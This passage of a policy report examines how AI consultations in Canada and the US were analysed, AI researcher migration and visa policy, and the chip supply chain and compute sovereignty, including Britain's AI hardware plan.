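A success rate of 90% would still leave up to 6,460 answers in the wrong category. Random errors would do little harm to a broad summary, but if a model tended to misread sarcasm, for example, most of the errors would be in answers from critics of AI. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet, pointed out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the ministry did not explain how it had defined success. BetaKit also complained that officials reported strong support for attracting AI talent without saying how many respondents had expressed it.

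The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, added that nobody outside the ministry knew the prompts, the criteria for each category or the checks that reviewers had made. Respondents could not opt out of having AI models process their answers. Three of the four models came from American companies, and the ministry did not disclose whether any personal data had left the country, even though the consultation was partly about sovereign infrastructure.

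BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* supplies some of the missing figures, using the dataset of answers that the ministry published. BetaKit's journalists drew up lists of keywords and used a program to count the entries that contained them. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. The minister's office referred BetaKit to the summary and the data but did not say how it had weighted the answers.

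A keyword count is easy to repeat, but it does not show whether a person who mentions ethics fears that AI will be unethical or thinks the ethical worries are exaggerated. Respondents may also have repeated words from the questions. Officials asked how to keep research "ethically grounded", and "ethics" and its variants were the most common word family in the answers. Officials also asked about the "business enabling environment", so the high rank of "environment" may partly reflect concerns about taxes and investment rather than pollution.

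In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) tried a different check on the task force's 32 reports. He gave them all to the AI services ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. The results included blunt warnings that Canada was good at research but slow to turn it into products, and a real dispute over regulation. Some experts wanted rules quickly, while others feared that broad rules would hold back Canadian firms and cover technology that Canada does not control. Geist thought the official summary had softened both points and created an "illusion of consensus".

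His method has the same weakness as the ministry's, because the result depends on the prompt, and a model asked for disagreements will probably produce some. But Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry who read some of the reports himself, reached a similar view. He found that the experts often agreed on the problems and differed on the solutions. The official summary also includes some of this disagreement, with calls for strict regulation of generative AI in one place and for streamlined rules in another. Officials could have shown the trade-off by reporting how many experts took each side.

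Even so, the ministry published enough for its critics to check its work, as Scassa acknowledged. The answers and the task force's reports were available at once, without a slow access-to-information request. Publishing the answers did take away some of the respondents' privacy. Officials removed names, but Attard-Frost warned that details about respondents' jobs and employers might still identify them.

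### Evidence of industry influence

Critics often suspect companies of using consultations to shape the rules that will bind them, which political scientists call regulatory capture. In one form, information capture, companies gain control by giving officials more technical material than anyone else can produce or check.

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in the sources that commenters cite. They collected the files of 40 requests or proposed rules on AI from ten federal agencies, choosing only those that had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The files held 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed those under two pages, near-copies and some unusable files. They used a language model to extract every citation and tested it against about a hundred comments they had marked by hand. They then sorted the commenters into six types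 and compared how much each type cited in comments of equal length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of respondent except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses cited websites far more often than anything else, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Just over half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

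The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a route to information capture. They called civil society groups "honest brokers", who broaden the choices before officials, and businesses "issue advocates", who promote one position. The citation counts are good evidence that companies do not overwhelm agencies with research papers. The labels are less well supported, because a group can cite many sources that all favour its own position, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used each source.

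Comparing comments of equal length also removes one advantage companies may have, the capacity to write more. A "website" may be a news story or a company's own technical report. Most importantly, Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a policy. They cite earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final federal rules.

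*Lost in Translation* is weaker evidence on capture, but direct evidence on whether officials listen. Colombia published its final policy six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final document did not mark any changes. Australia replied to submissions in an interim report and set up a temporary expert group that many respondents had wanted. The suggestions it answered came from an American software company (Salesforce), an insurers' association and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno still rated all three governments below "responsive", which seems harsh on Australia.

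A government that ignores the public may have ignored everyone or decided beforehand, rather than obeyed industry. Colombia had consulted academics and industry leaders before it opened its nine-day call. American companies can also lobby Congress and testify at hearings. A company that can talk to a minister in private has less need to put its best arguments in a public comment, and a researcher who reads only the comments won't learn about the conversation.

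## Keeping and attracting AI researchers

The Canadian and American consultations both drew calls to attract more AI talent. Before spending money on this, a government needs to know whether it is losing researchers. The best-known figures measure arrivals and retention separately. The number of AI experts moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, but 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025.

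### How analysts count researchers

Many studies of AI talent sample papers from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. Analysts record where each author earned a first degree, did graduate work and is now employed. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), part of the best-known series of this kind, treats these authors as roughly the top fifth of the field.

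The method uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. Someone who left Shanghai at 18 for a bachelor's degree in Michigan counts as American, so the method probably understates how many people in American laboratories grew up in China.

Data on researchers' current employers show how many work in a country at one moment (the stock), while migration data show how many arrive and leave over a year (the flow). The stock changes slowly because it includes people who arrived over decades, but the flow can collapse within months.

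Institutions' rankings also depend on the counting rules. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a viral chart of one AI conference that gave every institution a full count for each paper it appeared in, so a paper with authors at five universities counted five times. The chart's compiler also made a ranking by first author alone, which assigns each paper to one institution.

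### Where the authors work

MacroPolo, which has since closed, covered the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist later applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from December 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines the three rounds. Some of the earlier figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and one comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

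| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Authors at American institutions with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |

The American share nearly halved, but the conference grew from 1,428 papers to 5,290 over the same period. If the number of authors grew in step with the number of papers, the number of American authors roughly doubled and the number of Chinese authors grew about twelvefold. China added researchers much faster than the United States did and kept more of those it trained.

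The Economist also counted lead authors by place of work and found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States, the first time China had come out ahead. It urged caution because Chinese academics often need top conference papers to win promotion, and many of the best people in America now work in secretive frontier laboratories. Engineers who design training runs at these laboratories but publish nothing are not counted, so the figures probably understate American strength in the skills that frontier models need.

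MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 researchers included 100 who had a first degree from China and a post at an American institution. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, looked up where those 100 worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

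Historically, around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of 100, 87 stayed, which is compatible with no change because the margin of error is about seven points. This is reassuring about researchers who had already built careers in the United States by 2019, but it does not show whether students now in China will move there. Sheehan and Zhuang also saw signs that more of the best students were staying in China.

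A retention rate also counts all departures equally, though some matter more than others. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees, counts as one loss in a hundred. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, including the one that Valdria would run on its own machines.

A 2026 study for the Hoover Institution by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven foundational papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among all 356, the share would be 41% if the other 85 had all worked abroad and 65% if none had.

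Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors had ended up in China. This is consistent with the Carnegie result because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to live in China, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone who went to America and stayed. The study is better evidence that a Chinese company can reach the frontier largely with people who never left China, though popular accounts overstate this. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* attributes DeepSeek's model to a team educated entirely in China, but 80 authors in the Hoover study had held an American affiliation at some point, and they were its most cited group.

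### The 89% fall in arrivals

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% "in the last year alone". The two percentages have different baselines. For every 100 arrivals in 2017, there are now 11, and an 80% fall in the last year means there were 55 a year earlier (11 divided by 0.2).

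Arrivals dropped by 45 points over the years to 2024 and by another 44 in the last year, about half of the total decline. The Next Web (2026) reported that 80% of the decline occurred in that last year, which would put the 2024 figure at 82 rather than 55. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* that the decline was "accelerating 80%", which describes its speed, but added that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving.

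A country can keep gaining AI researchers even as arrivals collapse. Suppose Valdria had 5,000 AI researchers and nine left each year, while arrivals followed the American pattern, with 100 in 2017, 55 in the year before last and 11 last year. Migration would have added 91, 46 and two people in those years, so the total would still have grown, even without counting new graduates. If three more people had left last year, the total before graduates would have begun to shrink.

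The real American figures follow the same pattern. The chart accompanying the Stanford headline shows net flow (arrivals minus departures) as a twelve-month average, which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If the unit is people per month, as the averaging suggests, the United States gained about 3,900 researchers through migration in 2022 and about 310 in 2025. Stanford HAI estimates that the country now has 220,520 researchers, so the annual net gain fell from nearly 2% of that number to 0.14%.

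The net flow peaked in 2022, which suggests a late collapse rather than a steady decline from 2017. The data, from a firm called Zeki, identify only talent outside China, so they may miss much of the movement between the two producer states. The number of researchers in a country can also hold up long after arrivals fall. Students who did not come in 2025 would have finished their doctorates around 2030, so the gap in laboratories would appear then.

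### Faster visas

*Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for easier immigration among the replies to the White House. Two of the four writers work at CSET, one works at the Institute for Progress and one is an immigration lawyer. The paper notes that immigrants founded or co-founded 66% of the start-ups on a 2019 list of the most promising American AI companies, and that 72% of those founders first came on student visas.

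Most of their proposals need no new law. The Labor Department keeps a list, Schedule A, of occupations with too few American workers, and employers hiring for those jobs face less paperwork. Officials have not updated the list since the 1990s, and it covers nurses and physical therapists but no AI occupation. Foreign researchers on temporary visas who travel abroad can wait months for a renewal. Until 2004, the government handled renewals inside the country. Over 300,000 green cards, which grant permanent residence, have gone unused and could go to AI staff. The group also wants clearer treatment of founders on the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, because consular officers have rejected some who could not prove that they did not plan to settle in the United States.

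Institute for Progress (2025) made nearly the same requests in its own submission and referred readers to the joint one. The two submissions have overlapping authors and make one argument, so counting their recommendations separately would count that argument twice.

Faster visas would keep at most about 12 more of every 100 foreign graduates of American doctoral programmes in science and engineering, by a rough estimate from two findings that Oschinski and colleagues cite. Earlier research found that at least 65% of each year's foreign graduates since 2000 had stayed, so up to 35 in every 100 leave. In a survey of people with AI doctorates, a third of those who had left the country called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. Applying that share to the 35 gives about 12. Those 12 are worth keeping, but the other 23 left for reasons that faster visas would not change.

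The larger effect may be on people who have not yet come. Sheehan and Zhuang describe Chinese students who, from 2018, did not know whether visa renewal delays would keep them from finishing their degrees. Research on stay rates misses students who chose a Chinese university because of such stories.

### The American rules in force

The government has meanwhile moved to restrict skilled immigration. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers sponsored by American employers, and Congress caps most new ones at about 85,000 a year. On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers coming from abroad. According to The Korea Times' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), an H-1B usually costs $2,000 to $5,000.

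On 8 June 2026 a federal judge struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee, ruling that it usurped Congress's power over immigration and taxes, as the University of Michigan (2026) told its international staff. The order was on hold for some weeks, then took effect again when an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that a court in Washington had earlier upheld the fee, so the Supreme Court may have to settle the matter. Trump extended the fee to September 2027 anyway. On 30 September a court in California also blocked it (The National Law Review, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026).

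| Measure | Whom it affects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 payment | New H-1B workers coming from abroad | Two courts have blocked it; one appeal is pending |
| Lottery weighted by wage | Everyone in the capped H-1B lottery | In force |
| $103,265 fee | All capped petitions, including for students already in the country | Proposal only |
| Higher minimum wages | H-1B workers and employer-sponsored green cards | In final review |
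| Fixed end dates for student stays | Foreign students and exchange visitors | A court blocked it on 14 September |

The H-1B lottery gives an applicant one to four entries depending on the wage level of the job (Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm, *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season*, 2026). It favours a senior engineer over a new graduate at the same employer. This may be an improvement for frontier developers, because they pay at the top of the scale.

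The White House credits the $100,000 payment with cutting requests to process H-1B workers through consulates by nearly 97%, and registrations by the largest outsourcing firms by 92%, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). These figures are weak evidence about researchers, because outsourcing firms are not AI laboratories. The payment also came too late in 2025 to explain most of that year's fall in arrivals.

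The proposed fee could do more damage to AI research than the 2025 payment, which exempted people already in the United States on student visas. Most immigrant founders of leading AI companies arrived on those visas, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge for people who hold them. A frontier developer can absorb $103,265 for a researcher it badly wants, but a start-up with six employees often cannot. Universities can hire outside the H-1B cap and would not pay, so the fee would push graduates towards academic jobs, which Oschinski and colleagues say the visa rules already do.

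### Training researchers and paying them to stay

A government that cannot or will not admit more foreigners can train its own people. Sheehan and Zhuang want more money for American high schools, alongside research grants and reliable visas for foreign students. China is the strongest evidence for training people at home. About two-fifths of its university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American share, and its universities supplied half of the NeurIPS authors in 2025. The share of authors with an American first degree fell from 20% to 12% in six years.

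The drawback is that training researchers takes a long time. A sixteen-year-old who takes up mathematics this year will finish a doctorate in the late 2030s, after several generations of models. Oschinski and colleagues report that American employment of computer research scientists grew by 73% between 2015 and 2019, while their wages grew by 27%, four times the national average, which suggests that the supply of researchers lagged behind demand.

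Training researchers also does not ensure that they stay. According to MacroPolo, nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, and by 2022 only a fifth were staying to work in India. A country that pays for degrees but lacks interesting jobs for graduates subsidises laboratories abroad.

Higher pay can help, but small states will lose a bidding war. Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to recruit AI staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. One such bonus would use up Valdria's entire four-year budget for engineers and testing. China's Qiming Plan offers returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Chinese researchers who had returned told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being close to family outweighed the long hours.

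Interesting work in AI research requires access to compute. Sheehan and Zhuang note that five or ten years ago China had few places to do frontier work, and that Chinese companies have since closed much of that gap. Among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Better opportunities in China may have contributed, but suspicion and visa trouble in America also grew over those years, and nobody has separated the two causes. For a dependent state, a computing cluster for researchers may retain more people than a salary supplement of the same cost, since a company abroad can always offer a higher salary.

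### Screening foreign staff

In a March 2025 submission, the Institute for Progress says it wants to attract "superstar" foreign researchers and wants the government to help AI companies screen their personnel. It writes that foreign nationals have already stolen trade secrets from leading AI laboratories. It proposes that developers who receive federal help with permits and power should meet strict security standards, and that the Defense Department should build a pilot data centre able to withstand routine attacks by the most capable states. No AI training centre had reached that level of security at the time.

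The two aims conflict because the researchers security officials suspect most make up a large part of the workforce. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, the same share as earned one in America. Barring them would remove a third of the country's leading researchers and send many of them to its main rival.

Individual screening is less crude, but it is inefficient because thieves are rare. If two of a laboratory's 1,000 foreign researchers intend to steal, a screen that catches both and wrongly flags 5% of the others will also flag about 50 innocent people. The laboratory might still accept that many false positives if the two would have stolen the weights of a frontier model, but probably not if they would have taken only a few unpublished ideas.

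A company can hire openly and still protect its model weights, because weights are files. It can restrict them to a handful of people of any nationality and log every access. Everyone who worked on the model also has know-how, which no rule can take back when they change jobs. Limiting who may be hired would protect that know-how only if the rules also stopped Americans from moving to foreign companies.

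Suspicion of Chinese researchers has already done harm. Sheehan and Zhuang recall a series of high-profile indictments, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Last year Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China. Most of the 2019 group still stayed in America, which weakens the claim that suspicion drives established researchers out. Its effect on newcomers is probably larger and much harder to measure.

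Oschinski and colleagues report that many foreign inventors hesitate to found companies useful to defence because they cannot tell how the deemed-export rules apply to technology they invented themselves. Written guidance on this point would cost the government almost nothing and would not weaken any of the controls.

### Beijing's limits on travel

Oschinski and colleagues also proposed a new Project Paperclip, named after the programme that brought German rocket scientists to America, to identify staff at Chinese AI laboratories worth recruiting for defence. China has since made such recruitment harder. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials have begun to require some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Beijing has long restricted the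 travel of nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned firms, but seldom that of private employees.

The report relies on anonymous sources, and the ministry did not answer questions. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list or how senior they must be. Officials seem to choose people by their importance to the country rather than by job title. According to another Bloomberg report, relayed in late September by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the limits on private-sector staff began at the start of 2026, and the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission too.

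Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let Chinese authorities bar citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said the terms were vague and that outsiders would learn their scope only from actual cases (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

The limits can keep people who are already important from leaving, but China may also lose some of the researchers it wants. Young engineers who hope to work abroad now have a reason to leave before officials add them to the list, and Chinese scientists in California have a reason not to return. No data yet show either effect. China's retention had reached 68% before officials applied the limits to private firms, so Beijing was restricting a group that was already inclined to stay.

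### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada and Britain cannot use such methods and cannot match American pay, so they have competed through immigration rules and research posts. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas, and applicants filled every place within two days. It has also funded research chairs through its three national AI institutes since 2017. Britain's Global Talent visa admits researchers with a recognised endorsement even if they have no job offer.

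Stanford HAI counts 31,450 AI authors and inventors in Canada, or 76 for every 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States and 50 in Britain. But it puts Canada's net flow, which was strongly positive around 2020, at −7.1 in 2025, and Britain's at +5.2. If these flows are monthly, Canada lost about 85 people over the year, or 0.3% of its stock, and Britain gained about 62. A loss that small hardly matches the constant poaching that Canadian ministers describe. Arrivals in the United States also collapsed that year, so American restrictions did not automatically send researchers to Canada.

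The ministers could still be right if the 85 included the people around whom laboratories form. A net figure cannot show whether it did, but the Carnegie method could. Officials would find out where the researchers who held posts at the three national institutes in 2019 work today, and ask those who left what would have kept them.

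## Securing computing power and the chip supply

Researchers tend to go where they can get compute. To offer it, a government has to buy accelerators, which come from a supply chain that no state controls entirely.

### From chip design to electricity

The leading American designers of accelerators, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, do not make their own chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that etches other companies' circuits onto silicon wafers. The pieces cut from these wafers, called logic dies, do the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the dies supply data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer joins the logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The finished chips go into servers, which a cloud company or other operator runs in a data centre.

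| Step | Main suppliers | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | The United States |
| Lithography machines for advanced chips | ASML | One Dutch company |
| Fabrication of logic dies | TSMC | One Taiwanese company |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, with one American maker |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | The same Taiwanese company |
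| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | The United States |
| Electricity | National and local utilities | Nobody |

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and TSMC earns 70% of all foundry revenue, according to Insurance Journal (2026). TSMC's share of AI accelerators is even higher.

The scarcest component changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then expanded, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck. In the second half of 2025 the same four designers used nearly all the world's HBM. Its three makers have effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. HBM now makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's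 components, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

A state that depends on foreign chips can run short of them even if no government acts against it, because a ministry that orders a few thousand accelerators competes with companies that buy hundreds of thousands and can pay memory makers in advance.

Advanced logic has been easier to get. The four designers used only about 11% of the most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs when they needed more. Their room to expand this way will shrink as AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to a newer production process.

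In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group traces the AI supply chain back to raw materials, intermediate components and energy. It argues that the usual focus on chips makes the United States look stronger than it is and hides markets where China could gain ground.

Electricity is the part of the computing supply chain over which most governments have some control. AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months and its computing capacity every seven. Each year, power therefore grows 2.3 times and computing 3.3 times, so computing per watt rises by roughly 40%. A country that cannot buy new chips will pay for more electricity to do the same work on old ones.

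### American dependence on Taiwan

American companies design and own most AI accelerators but rely on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make them. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to subsidise domestic factories, and TSMC has built plants in Arizona. But wafers made there must be packaged before they can be used as accelerators, and Ho (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news site that nearly all advanced AI chips are still packaged in Taiwan.

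A blockade of Taiwan would stop American data centres growing, though existing ones could keep running. Without new chips, the largest site would stay the same size, whereas it would be 3.3 times as large after a year if it kept doubling every seven months. TSMC's other customers would stop growing too, so American developers would lose ground only to a country with its own chip factories. China has some, but Huawei also depends on memory chips. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign supplies of them, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

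Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The result therefore covers car and phone factories too, and does not show which country's AI developers would suffer more.

### Territory, operator and chip vendor

The location of a data centre does not determine who can shut it down, so *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) measures a country's position on three levels: how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors.

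The state where a data center is located can send in inspectors and apply its own law. The operator's home state can order the company to hand over data or stop a service, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer data requests wherever the data is stored. The chip vendor's home state has little control over installed chips but can refuse to license new ones.

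ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a census by three researchers of "cloud regions", clusters of linked data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. The census covered nine public cloud providers (three American, three Chinese and three European) with about 70% of the world market. Of 225 regions, 132 had accelerators, and these were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had hardware suitable for training, while the other nine could offer only inference. The EU had 27 of the regions with accelerators, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only South American country with accelerators, and South Africa the only African one.

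If the operator must be domestic as well, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries count as sovereign. If the chip vendor must also be domestic, the European countries no longer qualify, because most of the chips are Nvidia's.

The European total counts a region with a few hundred old accelerators the same as one with 50,000 new ones. An earlier census by the same researchers, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), shows how misleading this can be. In October 2023 China had 27 regions with accelerators and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions with Nvidia's H100, then the most powerful chip for training, were American. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could supply it. Both censuses also leave out private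 clusters and state supercomputers.

Using investment as a proxy for computing capacity avoids part of this problem. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, with a combined value of $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
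|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but they run the large ones. Their share of investment is 75% among projects with a known operator. Across all projects, it is between 48%, if none of the unidentified operators is American, and 84%, if all of them are.

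The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so they miss many of the largest recent projects, and some of the planned centres they include may never open. Most projects were found with an AI search tool and then checked by hand against their sources, so the sample favours publicised projects. China in particular discloses little. These limits are unlikely to reverse the main finding, that a government which attracts a data centre often gets an American operator with it.

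### Where the compute is now

Epoch AI's databases of 2026 measure several different things.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has gone since 2022 | 72% to the United States, about 10% to China | Who owns or rents the machines |
| Where it went in the first half of 2026 | 78% to the United States | Older machines |
| Who owned it at the end of 2025 | 71% with five American companies | Where the machines are |
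| The 60-odd largest AI data centres, July 2026 | Three in China | All smaller sites |

Epoch AI estimated each country's share from customs records, which cover most chips because the chips leave Taiwan after packaging. Ho reports that China received 18% of the chips by number, but these were weaker models and supplied only about 10% of the compute. Epoch AI's series shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of AI compute in early 2024 and that their share has grown since. The series converts every chip into H100 equivalents by peak speed, which overstates the capacity of chips that run well below their peak on real work.

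*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts large sites, including some still under construction. Size matters as well as number, since Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

None of these measures controls who uses the chips. Chinese developers rent machines in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia, so chips in a Malaysian data centre may be serving China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals supply about a fifth of China's AI compute.

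### Britain's £1.1 billion

Britain's plan for its own hardware is a good test case for these measures. In the *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promises "over £1.1 billion", and the plan's components add up to that total.

| Part | £ million |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer, including £400 million for specialised chips | 750 |
| Venture fund for hardware companies | up to 150 |
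| Innovation programme, including at least £20 million for a test laboratory | 120 |
| Skills | 80 |
| Hardware security research | 18 |
| Total | 1,118 |

The total already includes the £400 million. It excludes the state's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which may also invest in chip companies. It also excludes a second £750 million supercomputer, for the University of Edinburgh, which is easy to confuse with the one in the plan.

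Some of the announced money is not new, and some is not certain. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026), only £45 million of the skills budget is new, and ministers had already announced £100 million of the chip purchase. The venture fund is an investment that the state-owned British Business Bank hopes to recover, and it was still subject to due diligence in June. Without these items, about £833 million remains, of which £650 million is for a single supercomputer.

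That machine will join the AI Research Resource, the public computers that serve British researchers and start-ups. It will combine several kinds of processor, and ministers expect to switch it on in 2030. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices for large clusters, £750 million (about $1 billion) would buy between 20,000 and 35,000 accelerators, about 4% to 6% as many as Colossus 2 has today. The government expects the computer to be among the most advanced in the world that year, which is plausible if it is compared with other public research machines but not with the frontier developers' computers.

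### Scoring the British supercomputer

The three levels, with fabrication added as a fourth, give the following result.

| Level | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | British | Ministers have named no site, but they describe a national machine, and the existing ones are in Bristol and Cambridge |
| Operator | Probably British | Ministers have named nobody; universities run the existing machines |
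| Chip vendor | Mixed | British designers may win part of the £400 million, but the "proven" processors will probably be American |
| Fabrication | Foreign | Britain has no foundry for the most advanced logic chips |

If British designers won half of the money for specialised chips, they would supply £200 million of a £750 million machine, or 27%. If they won all of it, their share would be 53%, but foundries abroad would probably still make the chips.

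An American refusal to license the proven processors is the foreign decision most likely to stop the project, though nothing suggests that Washington intends one. However, since 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, partly to stop smuggling. ChinaTalk notes that buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. If officials added Britain to the list, Microsoft could keep importing chips for a data centre there while a British university waited for a licence. Using a domestic operator would then make the project's chip supply less secure, even though it improves the project's score on control.

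American rules could also apply to British-designed chips that contain enough American technology. A halt at TSMC would delay both American-designed and British-designed chips, and a shortage of Korean memory would delay any chip that needs HBM. These risks mostly affect chips that haven't been delivered, since installed chips would keep working.

### Designing chips at home

The UK hardware plan aims to make Britain a supplier that other countries need. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, had recommended a sovereign industry in AI chip design. The government has since bought stakes in two AI chip designers, Olix and Fractile. It invested in Olix in July 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "Countries that build chips will build leverage." Fractile raised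 more than £500 million in November at a valuation of over £5 billion.

The state also promises to buy chips that do not exist yet, provided they meet specifications agreed beforehand. DSIT has set aside £150 million of the supercomputer's budget for such an advance market commitment, which covers chips that run trained models. A start-up can show the commitment to investors, and the public pays nothing for a design that fails.

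The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) presents the Fractile deal as a way to depend less on "fragile overseas supply chains". Design alone will not achieve this, since the chips still need a foundry. DSIT acknowledges that advanced fabrication is concentrated abroad and hard for small companies to access. It proposes a network of trusted foundry partners and does not intend to replicate the whole supply chain. A British design that worked without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would need one fewer foreign supplier, which may be the most that a design industry can do for security of supply.

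Foreign ownership is another weakness. Fractile's new investors include CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company. Silicon Valley investors will run the new venture fund, and most of Arm, the Cambridge company DSIT holds up as the model, belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank. Foreign money helps these companies grow, but it also makes it easier for them to move abroad or sell to foreign buyers, which ministers say has happened too often to British inventions.

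The argument from leverage is better than the one from self-sufficiency. If American data centres came to need British chips, Washington would have a reason to keep supplying Britain. They do not yet depend on either company's chips. DSIT also expects the British semiconductor industry to be short of 10,400 workers by 2030.

### Hosting foreign chips

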